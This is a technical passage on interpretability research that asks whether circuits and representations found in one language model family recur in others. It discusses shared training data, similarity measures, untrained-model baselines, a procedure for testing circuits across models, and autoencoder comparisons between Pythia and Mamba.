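Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*. They call the models "independently trained", meaning that they differ in architecture, training objective, optimization and data curation, but not necessarily in data sources. They acknowledge in an appendix that "complete independence of training data is unattainable" for models of this scale. They state that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia.

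The developers have confirmed only part of this. Meta named Llama 1's sources, which included Common Crawl and books from the Pile, Pythia's training corpus, but disclosed less about the next generations. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the corpus as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text, but doesn't name the sites or collections that supplied the web data. Google and Mistral AI have not released the training text of Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B either, so outsiders can't measure how much text any two of these families share.

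One model can also influence another by helping to select its training data. Meta used classifiers trained on Llama 2's labels to pick web pages containing code and reasoning for Llama 3, and it experimented with similar classifiers for general quality. Llama 3's training data also extends to the end of 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may contain text generated by OpenAI's models.

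Meta also used its largest Llama 3 model, the 405B, to improve the smaller ones during post-training, the stage in which a model learns to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned 8B and 70B models are therefore not independent of the 405B model, even though they have their own weights.

Developers also reuse each other's tokenizers. Most of Llama 3's vocabulary comes from OpenAI's tiktoken, and Meta reports that the tokens it added did not change how English text is split. A similarity between Llama 3 and another model with a tiktoken vocabulary could therefore come from tokens that both developers took from OpenAI.

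Models from different developers can share a lineage. DeepSeek's distilled models started from Qwen and Llama weights, and the Japanese model Swallow started from Llama 2 weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers statistical tests of whether a model was trained independently of an earlier one, but the tests need the earlier model's training data. Developers may withhold that data because of copyright liability or competition. The study suggests they could disclose a small part instead, such as the order in which the model processed Wikipedia articles.

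### How much shared text affects a model's guesses

Some models have documented training data, so researchers can measure how much more alike models are when they share data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 models 250 prompts that test knowledge. They applied the logit lens near the last layer and listed the 20 tokens each model favoured most. The similarity of two models on a prompt is the number of tokens on both lists divided by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists. If the lists share ten tokens, for example, the similarity is 10/30 ≈ 0.33. Wu and colleagues then subtracted the similarity between lists for unrelated prompts, to correct for tokens that both models favour whatever the prompt.

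| Relationship between the two models | Pairs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Identical training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same family, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models that shared all their training text were about as similar as models that shared weights. However, the three pairs with identical data are all Pythia models, so they also share a design and a tokenizer. Wu, Zhao and Chen therefore added other models trained on the Pile and compared the tokens at the output layer. Pythia models had a similarity of 0.43 with each other, with GPT-NeoX-20B and with RWKV, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Their similarity was 0.35 with Cerebras-GPT, which comes from another organisation and has a different tokenizer, and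 0.15 with unrelated models.

If shared text explains the similarity between models, the similarity should survive a large change of architecture, and it did with RWKV. The figure for Cerebras-GPT may be lower because two tokenizers can split the same answer into different pieces.

Knowing the same right answers doesn't explain the similarity either, at least early in training. After 0.7% of training, two sizes of Pythia were already making similar wrong guesses. Their similarity was 0.25, though the right answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts.

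These figures describe outputs, and two models can produce the same output by different mechanisms. Still, the figures suggest that finding a mechanism in both Pythia and GPT-NeoX is weaker evidence than finding it in two independent models. Comparing outputs is also too imprecise to establish a model's exact lineage. For five DeepSeek distillations, the true base model was always among the two most similar candidates, but it ranked first for only one of them.

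### Counting related models

Statisticians have a standard correction for related observations, the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Suppose a family has m models whose results have the same variance σ² and a correlation of r with each other. The variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (m − 1)r] / m

The average of n independent models has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

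n = m / [1 + (m − 1)r]

If the families are independent of one another, their effective sizes add up. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models for their three retrieval mechanisms: three from Gemma 2, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. With r = 0.8, these count as

3/2.6 + 4/3.4 + 2/1.8 ≈ 1.15 + 1.18 + 1.11 ≈ 3.4 models

The value of 0.8 is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. The table shows how the total depends on it.

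| Assumed r within a family | Effective number of models |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 3.0 |

When r is 0.8, a family counts as at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 models, however many sizes the developer releases. A fifth Qwen model would add about 0.01 to the total, while a model from a new, independent family would add 1.

The families are unlikely to be fully independent, because they were probably trained on much of the same web text. If models from different families also had a correlation of 0.3, again only as an illustration, the nine models would count as about two independent models. Adding more families could never raise that number above 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

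The value of r depends on the claim. For the location of retrieval heads in a base model and its chat version, it should be close to 1. For the role of early attention in factual recall, it may be much lower, since Choe and colleagues got different results from two Llama models. When every tested model has the mechanism, the results don't vary, so researchers can't estimate r from them. The token similarities in the previous comparison can't replace r, because they measure how much guesses overlap, not how well the results of mechanism tests agree.

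### Untrained models as a baseline

Architecture can make models similar before training. Researchers measure this by comparing models that still have their random starting weights. These models have learned nothing, so any similarity between them must come from their design, the inputs or the similarity measure.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, made this comparison with 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard index of similarity between two models' activations. Let X and Y be tables of the two models' activations, with one row per problem and each column centred on zero. Then

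CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The index is 1 if the two models arrange the problems in the same pattern, even if one pattern is a rotated or enlarged version of the other. It is 0 if their activations don't vary together at all.

Untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that transformers start out similar because they share a design, and that training makes them less similar.

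The size of the gap between trained and untrained models is doubtful. Elsewhere in the study, the same 14 trained models have a CKA of 0.830 on problems that most of them solve and 0.897 on problems that most of them fail. Usama and Chang don't reconcile these figures with 0.612. If the higher figures are right, trained models are about as similar as untrained ones, and training may not make them less similar. Whichever figures are right, a CKA of 0.86 between two trained models would not be evidence that they learned the same thing.

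Other measures give untrained models very different scores. Shang and colleagues rotate one model's representations to match the other's as closely as possible, then compare the directions between pairs of inputs:

cos(aᵢ − aⱼ, bᵢ − bⱼ)

One measure compares the direction from one input's vector to another's across two models. For example, it might compare the direction from "cat" to "dog" in Llama with the same direction in Gemma. This measure averaged 0.91 for concepts and 0.73 for image captions in pairs of trained language models, but was close to zero for untrained models. A second measure captures how similar the difference between the two models' vectors is across inputs. It was between 0.87 and 0.96 in all conditions, including with random weights.

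A baseline from untrained models therefore applies only to the measure used to compute it. CKA and the direction measure may give different results because Shang and colleagues first rescale each model's activations to have equal variance in every direction, whereas CKA depends mostly on the few directions with the largest variance. Untrained models may be similar in those directions because they receive the same inputs. Shang and colleagues did not calculate CKA, so they don't test this explanation.

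A near-zero baseline rules out architecture as the only cause of the agreement, but it doesn't separate the effect of shared training text from that of the task's demands. Shang and colleagues point out that directions in vision and language models also agree, although the models learn from different kinds of data. That agreement is much weaker, at 0.31 for individual captions and images, so shared text could still account for some of the agreement between language models, and they call the question open.

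### Similar representations without a shared mechanism

Even when two models have learned similar representations overall, this doesn't show that they share a mechanism, because a mechanism may use only a small part of those representations. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to representations of numbers has nine terms, while each activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions. Two models could therefore be similar in almost every other respect without sharing the helix, and they could also share it despite being mostly different.

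In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) found that the similarity between models' representations is mostly coarse. They tested 16 models, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and older ones such as BERT. For each model, they ranked all pairs of sentences by the distance between their vectors, then correlated the rankings of different models. On web text, the correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among close neighbours (the nearest 0.5% of sentences). Two models might both place a sentence about cooking far from one about football, but differ on which of two cooking sentences is closer to a third.

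They also changed the sentences given to one model but not the other. Replacing "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" with "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel", and making similar changes to other sentences, reduced the correlation from 0.43 to 0.18. Swapping who did what, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", hardly changed the correlation.

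A mechanism that tracks who did what has to distinguish those two sentences. The measure barely distinguishes them, so a high score can't show that two models track roles in the same way. The models may still represent the roles. Wu and Khosla averaged the activations over all the tokens in a sentence, which may have removed that information.

The correlation was still 0.31 when both models read lists of invented words, which have neither meaning nor sentence structure. Wu and Khosla report no comparison with untrained models, or between models that share training data and models that don't, so it is unclear how much of the correlation comes from architecture, tokenization or training text.

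Two models may also hold the same information but use it differently, or not at all. Usama and Chang trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the evidence for shared information is modest. When they removed the directions the probe relied on, only 1.5% of answers changed, but that test could use just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. On 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed. The models might still use this information in a form that a linear probe can't capture.

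Usama and Chang made similar comparisons using CKA, a measure of representational similarity. CKA was 0.875 in layers before a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in the layers after that point. They infer that findings about input processing should apply across architectures, but that findings about later reasoning circuits are unlikely to.

This inference goes further than the evidence. The early-layer figure is barely above the 0.864 for untrained models, which have no learned circuits to share. The later-layer figure doesn't rule out a shared circuit that uses only a few dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that patching in a helix for the sum affected the answers of models from two developers, and a low CKA would not contradict that finding.

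They also found that ablating a single head changed up to 63% of answers in some models but at most 20% in two others, and they attribute the difference to grouped-query attention in those two. But they class Qwen2.5-1.5B as having ordinary multi-head attention, while Choe and colleagues list it as grouped-query. If Choe and colleagues are right, the attention type doesn't explain the difference.

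### Predicting the next model and proving necessity

Shared training data is not necessarily a problem when researchers only want to predict what they will see in the next model. A researcher who asks whether a new open model will have retrieval heads is usually asking about another transformer trained on web text. If web text produced the retrieval heads in Llama and Qwen, it will probably produce them in the new model too.

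The overlap between families doesn't cause error in such a prediction, because the new model shares it. The correction for including several models from one family still applies. Under the illustrative assumptions above, nine models in three families count as only three or four independent models for a prediction about a fourth family.

The prediction that a mechanism will reappear becomes less reliable the more the new model differs from those already studied. The finding that Llama 2 processes other languages through English applied reasonably well to Mistral 7B but poorly to LLM-jp, which was trained equally on Japanese and English.

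The claim that a mechanism is necessary is much stronger, because it means that any model that does the task well must have the mechanism, including models with other training text and architectures. Finding the mechanism in more web-trained transformers adds little support for this claim, since the same alternative explanations remain open. One capable model without the mechanism would refute it. For example, OLMo 2 32B adds more accurately than Llama 3 8B, although its number embeddings have little of the usual periodic pattern. The pattern is therefore not necessary for accurate addition, even if it is still reasonable to expect it in a new model with similar number tokens.

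Shang and colleagues draw this distinction in their own results. They have not shown that high performance requires the geometry their models share, and other geometries may work equally well.

A claim that a mechanism is necessary also has to specify the task precisely. Li and Webb's networks relied on an abstract representation of a rule when the tokens' roles varied in training, but not when each token always had the same role. A researcher who studied only the first case might wrongly conclude that the rule itself requires such a representation.

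## How to test a known circuit in a new model family

A test that fails to find a mechanism in a new model is hard to interpret, even when researchers have good reason to expect the mechanism there. The mechanism may be absent, or the prompts, interventions and thresholds may suit only the original model. The steps below rule out these other explanations one at a time.

### The procedure

1. State the claim without layer or head numbers. For copy suppression, "some head attends to an earlier copy of the token the model is predicting and lowers its logit" applies to any transformer.

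2. Reproduce the original result with the code that will run on the new model. This is the positive control. If the code can't find the mechanism where it is known to exist, a failure elsewhere says nothing about the new model.

3. Confirm that the new model can do the task. Otherwise there may be no mechanism to find. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, focus on models that reach at least 75% accuracy on a task. GPT-2 Small chose the right name in 92% of prompts like the one about Mary and John, but got only 6% of simple multiple-choice questions right.

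4. Rebuild the prompts for the new tokenizer, so that an edit at one token covers the same content in both models. Mueller and colleagues used only names that are single tokens in every model they tested. The prompts that supply replacement activations need the same care. If they replace "John" with a random name, the test is no longer about choosing between Mary and John.

5. Search the whole model by function, and use relative depth only as a starting point. In entity tracking, for example, the heads that select where to look are proportionally earlier in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma-2-9B.

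6. Adapt the interventions to the architecture. In a model with rotary positions, copy keys before the rotation, or they will bring their old positions with them. With grouped-query attention, changing one key redirects every head in the group, so change the query or the output to test a single head. Because normalisation rescales the residual stream, the same vector has less effect in a model with longer activations. Set its length as a share of the typical activation's length.

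7. Recalibrate noise and thresholds on prompts that the main test won't use. The noise level that suited GPT-2 XL could barely disturb another model or disrupt it completely, so adjust the noise until the new model loses a similar share of the correct answer's probability.

8. Repeat each intervention with random vectors of the same length or with the same number of random heads from the same layers. This separates the specific effect from general damage.

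9. Test for compensation before calling a component unimportant. Measure its direct effect, then ablate it together with possible backups.

10. Before the main test, write down which result would count as a failure and how large and accurate the model must be for the test to count. Otherwise, it is easy to decide after a failure that the model was too small.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) follows several of these steps. The researchers found a circuit in Qwen2.5 and repeated some of their experiments in Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-0.6B. They looked for heads from which a probe could read a sequence's hidden context with more than 85% accuracy, then ablated these heads and, as a control, random ones. They report that the results generally matched those from Qwen2.5. Qwen3 is from the same developer as Qwen2.5,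 so the other three models provide the cross-family evidence.

Compensation can also make it look as if two models use different circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons on the same seven chains of facts in three models. Patching the full group changed the answer for six of the seven chains in every model, and patching random neurons never did. But for one chain in Qwen3-1.7B, four in Llama-3.2-1B and five in Gemma-3-1B, subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Two searches of the same model could therefore find different neurons and both be correct.

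### A worked test with three people

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new model uses binding IDs, the labels that mark a name and a country as a pair. The prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France, Bob in the capital of Thailand, and Carol in the capital of Italy. The researcher first checks that the model can name each person's city.

The researcher next estimates the difference between each pair's ID vector and the first pair's, separately for names and countries. Feng and Steinhardt found binding information at both the name and the token after it, so they edited both positions. In a new model, the researcher has to check which positions carry this information.

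The main intervention shifts the IDs in a cycle, π(0) = 1, π(1) = 2 and π(2) = 0. For the name in pair k,

new activation = old activation + Δ_E(π(k)) − Δ_E(k)

where Δ_E(k) = b_E(k) − b_E(0) is the estimated difference. Alice now has Bob's ID, Bob has Carol's and Carol has Alice's. The same shift for countries gives France the ID that Bob's name still has. The table shows the answers that the binding-ID account predicts.

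| IDs shifted | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Bangkok | Rome |
| Names | Bangkok | Rome | Paris |
| Countries | Rome | Paris | Bangkok |
| Both | Paris | Bangkok | Rome |

Shifting the names moves the answers in the opposite direction from shifting the countries, so scoring the country shift with the answer key for the name shift would give a perfect result a score of zero. With only two name-country pairs, both shifts would swap the two answers.

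The researcher corrects the scores for position, as Feng and Steinhardt did, and takes the highest-scoring of the three cities as the model's answer. Guessing would be right a third of the time on average. With 100 independent answers, its accuracy would fall between about 0.24 and 0.43 in 95% of runs, so an accuracy of 0.40 would not be evidence of binding IDs.

The researcher should report how often the model follows each of the three possible pairings. The figures below are invented for illustration.

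| Original pairing | Predicted shift | Opposite shift | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.04 | The model uses the IDs as predicted |
| 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.03 | The edit missed the IDs, was too weak, or the model binds in another way |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | The edit destroyed the information about the pairs |
| 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.05 | The edit was only partly effective, or the model also uses another mechanism |

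The prediction failed in both the second and third rows, but only the second could become evidence against binding IDs. The researcher would first try stronger vectors and other token positions. If the answers still follow the original pairing, and the same code works in LLaMA, the new model probably does not use additive IDs of this kind. In the third row, the researcher can use random vectors of the same length to check whether the edit was too large.

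If the first row's pattern appears, shifting both sets of IDs should restore the original answers. If that doesn't restore them, the edits may be changing the model's answers without changing a match between names and countries.

The researcher should then lengthen the list, since three pairs are too few to test a general method of binding. Chance accuracy is 0.14 with seven pairs and 0.05 with 20. A shift of one place is a poor test in a long list, because a model that tracks position imprecisely could give the neighbouring answer without any edit. With a shift of seven places, the model should give the twelfth person's city when asked about the fifth person. Answers close to the twelfth place would suggest an imprecise ID, while answers close to the fifth would suggest that the edit had little effect.

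Researchers should also break down the scores by the list position the new ID points to, because an average would hide differences between positions. For example, again with invented figures, a model might follow the shift 90% of the time near the ends of the list but 20% of the time in the middle, where it mostly keeps the original pairing. It probably uses position at the ends and another mechanism in the middle, such as looking up the name itself.

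### Automated circuit discovery

For tasks without such a specific hypothesis, researchers can let software search for the circuit. Activation patching every connection takes a separate run for each one, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation in the original run, a′ is the activation from the other prompt, and m is the model's preference for the correct answer. The gradient ∂m/∂a gives the change in m for a very small change in a, so the estimate can be poor when a′ is far from a. Using integrated gradients is more accurate because it averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

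Mueller and colleagues compare a circuit with the full model using

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(full model) − m(empty)]

where "empty" means that every component has its activation from the other prompt. A circuit with f = 1 has the same preference for the correct answer as the full model. They calculate f for circuits of many sizes and measure the average distance from 1, so a score of 0 is best.

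The benchmark's second track tests whether researchers can find a particular variable inside the model. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then retrieves its letter. If the right answer is option 4 in one prompt and option 2 in another, copying only the position from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer with the letter that labels option 2 in the first prompt. For addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. The table shows results from integrated gradients for circuits and from distributed alignment search for variables. Distributed alignment search trains a set of directions in the activations so that swapping the values along them between prompts has the predicted effect.

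| Model | Circuit distance, names | Circuit distance, multiple choice | Position variable, best layer | Carry variable, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 100% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.04 | 0.06 | 93% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.14 | 91% | 65% |

Random circuits had distances of 0.68 to 0.75 on these tasks. The method therefore finds circuits that behave like the full model in all four families, but low distances don't show that the circuits resemble one another.

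The position variable is better evidence for a shared mechanism, because the same intervention gave the predicted answer in three families. The carry results also show that a hypothesis can fail even with the training. Mueller and colleagues describe Gemma's result as no better than chance and suggest that the gap between Gemma and Llama comes from their tokenizers. The models may have no carry variable, or they may represent it in a form that this method can't capture. For the names task, the benchmark's first results come only from GPT-2 Small, where the search for variables was limited to heads that researchers had already identified.

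A search method that works in one model can fail in another. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports results from three teams that entered new circuit-finding methods in the benchmark. One method, which scores whole paths through the model, had a distance of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 Small but 0.57 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Another matched or beat the earlier methods on most tasks but had a distance of 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.14 for integrated gradients. A positive control in GPT-2 would not have revealed either problem, so a researcher should try a second method before concluding that a circuit is absent.

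Even exact patching of each connection did worse than the estimates in Qwen, with a distance of 0.49 on the names task. Mueller and colleagues suggest this happened because the method is slow, so they used too few examples. Both methods also score one connection at a time, so they can miss backups that matter only in combination.

### Comparing the circuits that a search finds

Researchers sometimes measure the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits this way within single models, using different versions of the same task. The tasks included entity binding in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The average overlap among the top 5% of connections was only 0.30 to 0.66, and some circuits didn't work on another version of their own task.

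*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026), a preprint, reports overlaps of 0.38 to 0.73 between circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. These figures are hard to interpret because the method matches features across models by how similarly they respond to text, and the overlap depends on those matches. Researchers need to compare a cross-family overlap with a baseline, measured in the same way, between circuits found in a single model using the original prompts and reworded ones.

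A known circuit can also help predict where to look in another model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a learned mapping to predict a larger model's component scores from a smaller model's. The predictions worked best from the 1B to the 3B Llama 3 model and less well for larger size gaps and for Qwen2.5. All of these predictions were between sizes within a family, which is easier than predicting across families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), based on models of about 1 billion parameters, is more pessimistic about moving circuits between architectures. It suggests looking for regularities shared by a class of models and then searching each model separately.

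### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to compare models that have no corresponding heads or neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) used them to compare Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads.

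They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer's output in both models, then recorded every feature's activity on 1 million tokens of text. For each Pythia feature i, they found the Mamba feature j whose activity correlated with it most:

score of feature i = maxⱼ correlation(vᵢ, vⱼ)

| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
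| The same Pythia model, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

These baselines are the most useful part of the design because they show that the architecture doesn't explain the whole gap between 0.74 and 1. Training new autoencoders on the same model already lowers the score to 0.81, and changing the seed lowers it to 0.76. Matched features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. For example, features from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 usually matched ones near layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

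However, both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, so the comparison is weak evidence about families trained on different data. The features with scores close to 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix, while more complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Each Pythia feature was also compared with about 590,000 Mamba features, presumably twice as many as in the second Pythia model, and a larger pool tends to raise the best score. Finally, a high correlation means only that two features are active on the same text, and the models could still use them differently.

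Wang and colleagues traced how Mamba continues a repeated sequence such as "A B … A", where the next token should be B. Like a transformer with induction heads, Mamba stores A and B together and retrieves B when A returns. But it combines them one token later than a transformer does, at the token after B, using a step that mixes neighbouring tokens. A search for the transformer's exact arrangement would therefore have missed Mamba's version of the mechanism.

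Autoencoder features can also be a poor choice for testing a specific hypothesis. In Mueller and colleagues' test of the position variable, the best layer in Gemma reached 65% with autoencoder features, 84% with the activation's ordinary dimensions and 93% with distributed alignment search. A new model may therefore still have the variable even if no single autoencoder feature corresponds to it.

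### Attribution graphs in several model families

Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used them to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Anthropic first applied this method to its own models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku.

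In *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (August 2025), Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode reviewed attempts to repeat this work. Several groups had rebuilt the method independently and reproduced many of the original findings.

| Model | Task | What the graphs showed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | The capital of the state containing Dallas | "Texas" features led to "say Austin" features, alongside a direct route from Dallas |
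| Llama-3.2-1B | Ambiguous sentence openings | Features for clause boundaries influenced how the model continued |
| GPT-2 | A later year than 1711 | Many narrow rules raised or lowered particular numbers |

The Gemma result repeats a kind of mechanism found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which also reasons through intermediate steps. The other two results concern different tasks, so they show that the method works in more families but don't show that one mechanism recurs in all of them. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the GPT-2 result differed somewhat from an earlier account of the same behaviour. Goodfire suggests that sparse replacement models may break a mechanism down differently.

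The attribution graphs of addition by Lindsey and colleagues are a clear example of this problem. They show features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for certain combinations of numbers, and don't recover the helix. Two researchers could therefore study the same model and report different mechanisms because one used transcoders and the other fitted a helix. A graph also covers only one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. In many graphs, the transcoders fail to reproduce so much of the model's computation that researchers can't trace the important steps.

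One check is to repeat the analysis without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) did this for one of the original case studies, using the model's own neurons, and found similar results.

### A scale for the verdict

The verdict should be the strongest claim that the new model's test results support. If the model does the task well but repeatedly fails a reliable test of the mechanism, the verdict is only "same behaviour", which is a real negative result. Mamba's handling of repeated sequences supports "same causal steps", because Mamba stores and retrieves the same information as a transformer but uses different components.

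| Verdict | What the evidence must show | In the binding test |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | The new model does the task well | It names the right city for each person |
| Same function | A component or representation has the claimed effect, and random controls don't | Shifting the IDs moves the answers as predicted |
| Same causal steps | Interventions on each step have the predicted effects, in the claimed order | The two shifts cancel out, and the last token holds the pair's ID before it holds the city |
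| Same implementation | The same kinds of components carry out each step in the same way | In both models, attention heads match an ID in the query with one in the key |
| Inconclusive | The positive control fails, the model can't do the task, or random edits have the same effect | All three pairings score about a third, with random vectors too |
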